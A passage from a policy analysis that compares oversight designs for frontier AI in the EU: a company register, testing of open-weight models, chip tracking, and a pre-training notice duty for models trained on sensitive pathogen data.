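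Adding a company register would probably be the easiest way to improve the EU's system. It would cover the internal model through regular reports from perhaps a dozen firms worldwide, which already produce much of the information for their own use. It would not cover the open-weight model. The best option for that case is to test leading open models regardless of their compute. Officials could do this without the developer's cooperation, but usually only once the model is public.

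Chip tracking gives earlier notice of large systems, but the EU already requires notice at about the start of training for models headed for its market. Tracking chips would therefore mainly help find developers that fail to notify or that plan to keep a model in-house. This is a real gain, but it requires a much larger reporting system, and someone must still ask what the chips are for.

None of these designs reliably covers the biology model before its release. The duty to give notice before training on sensitive pathogen data, discussed earlier, could cover it with few extra filings if the model used such data and its developer complied.
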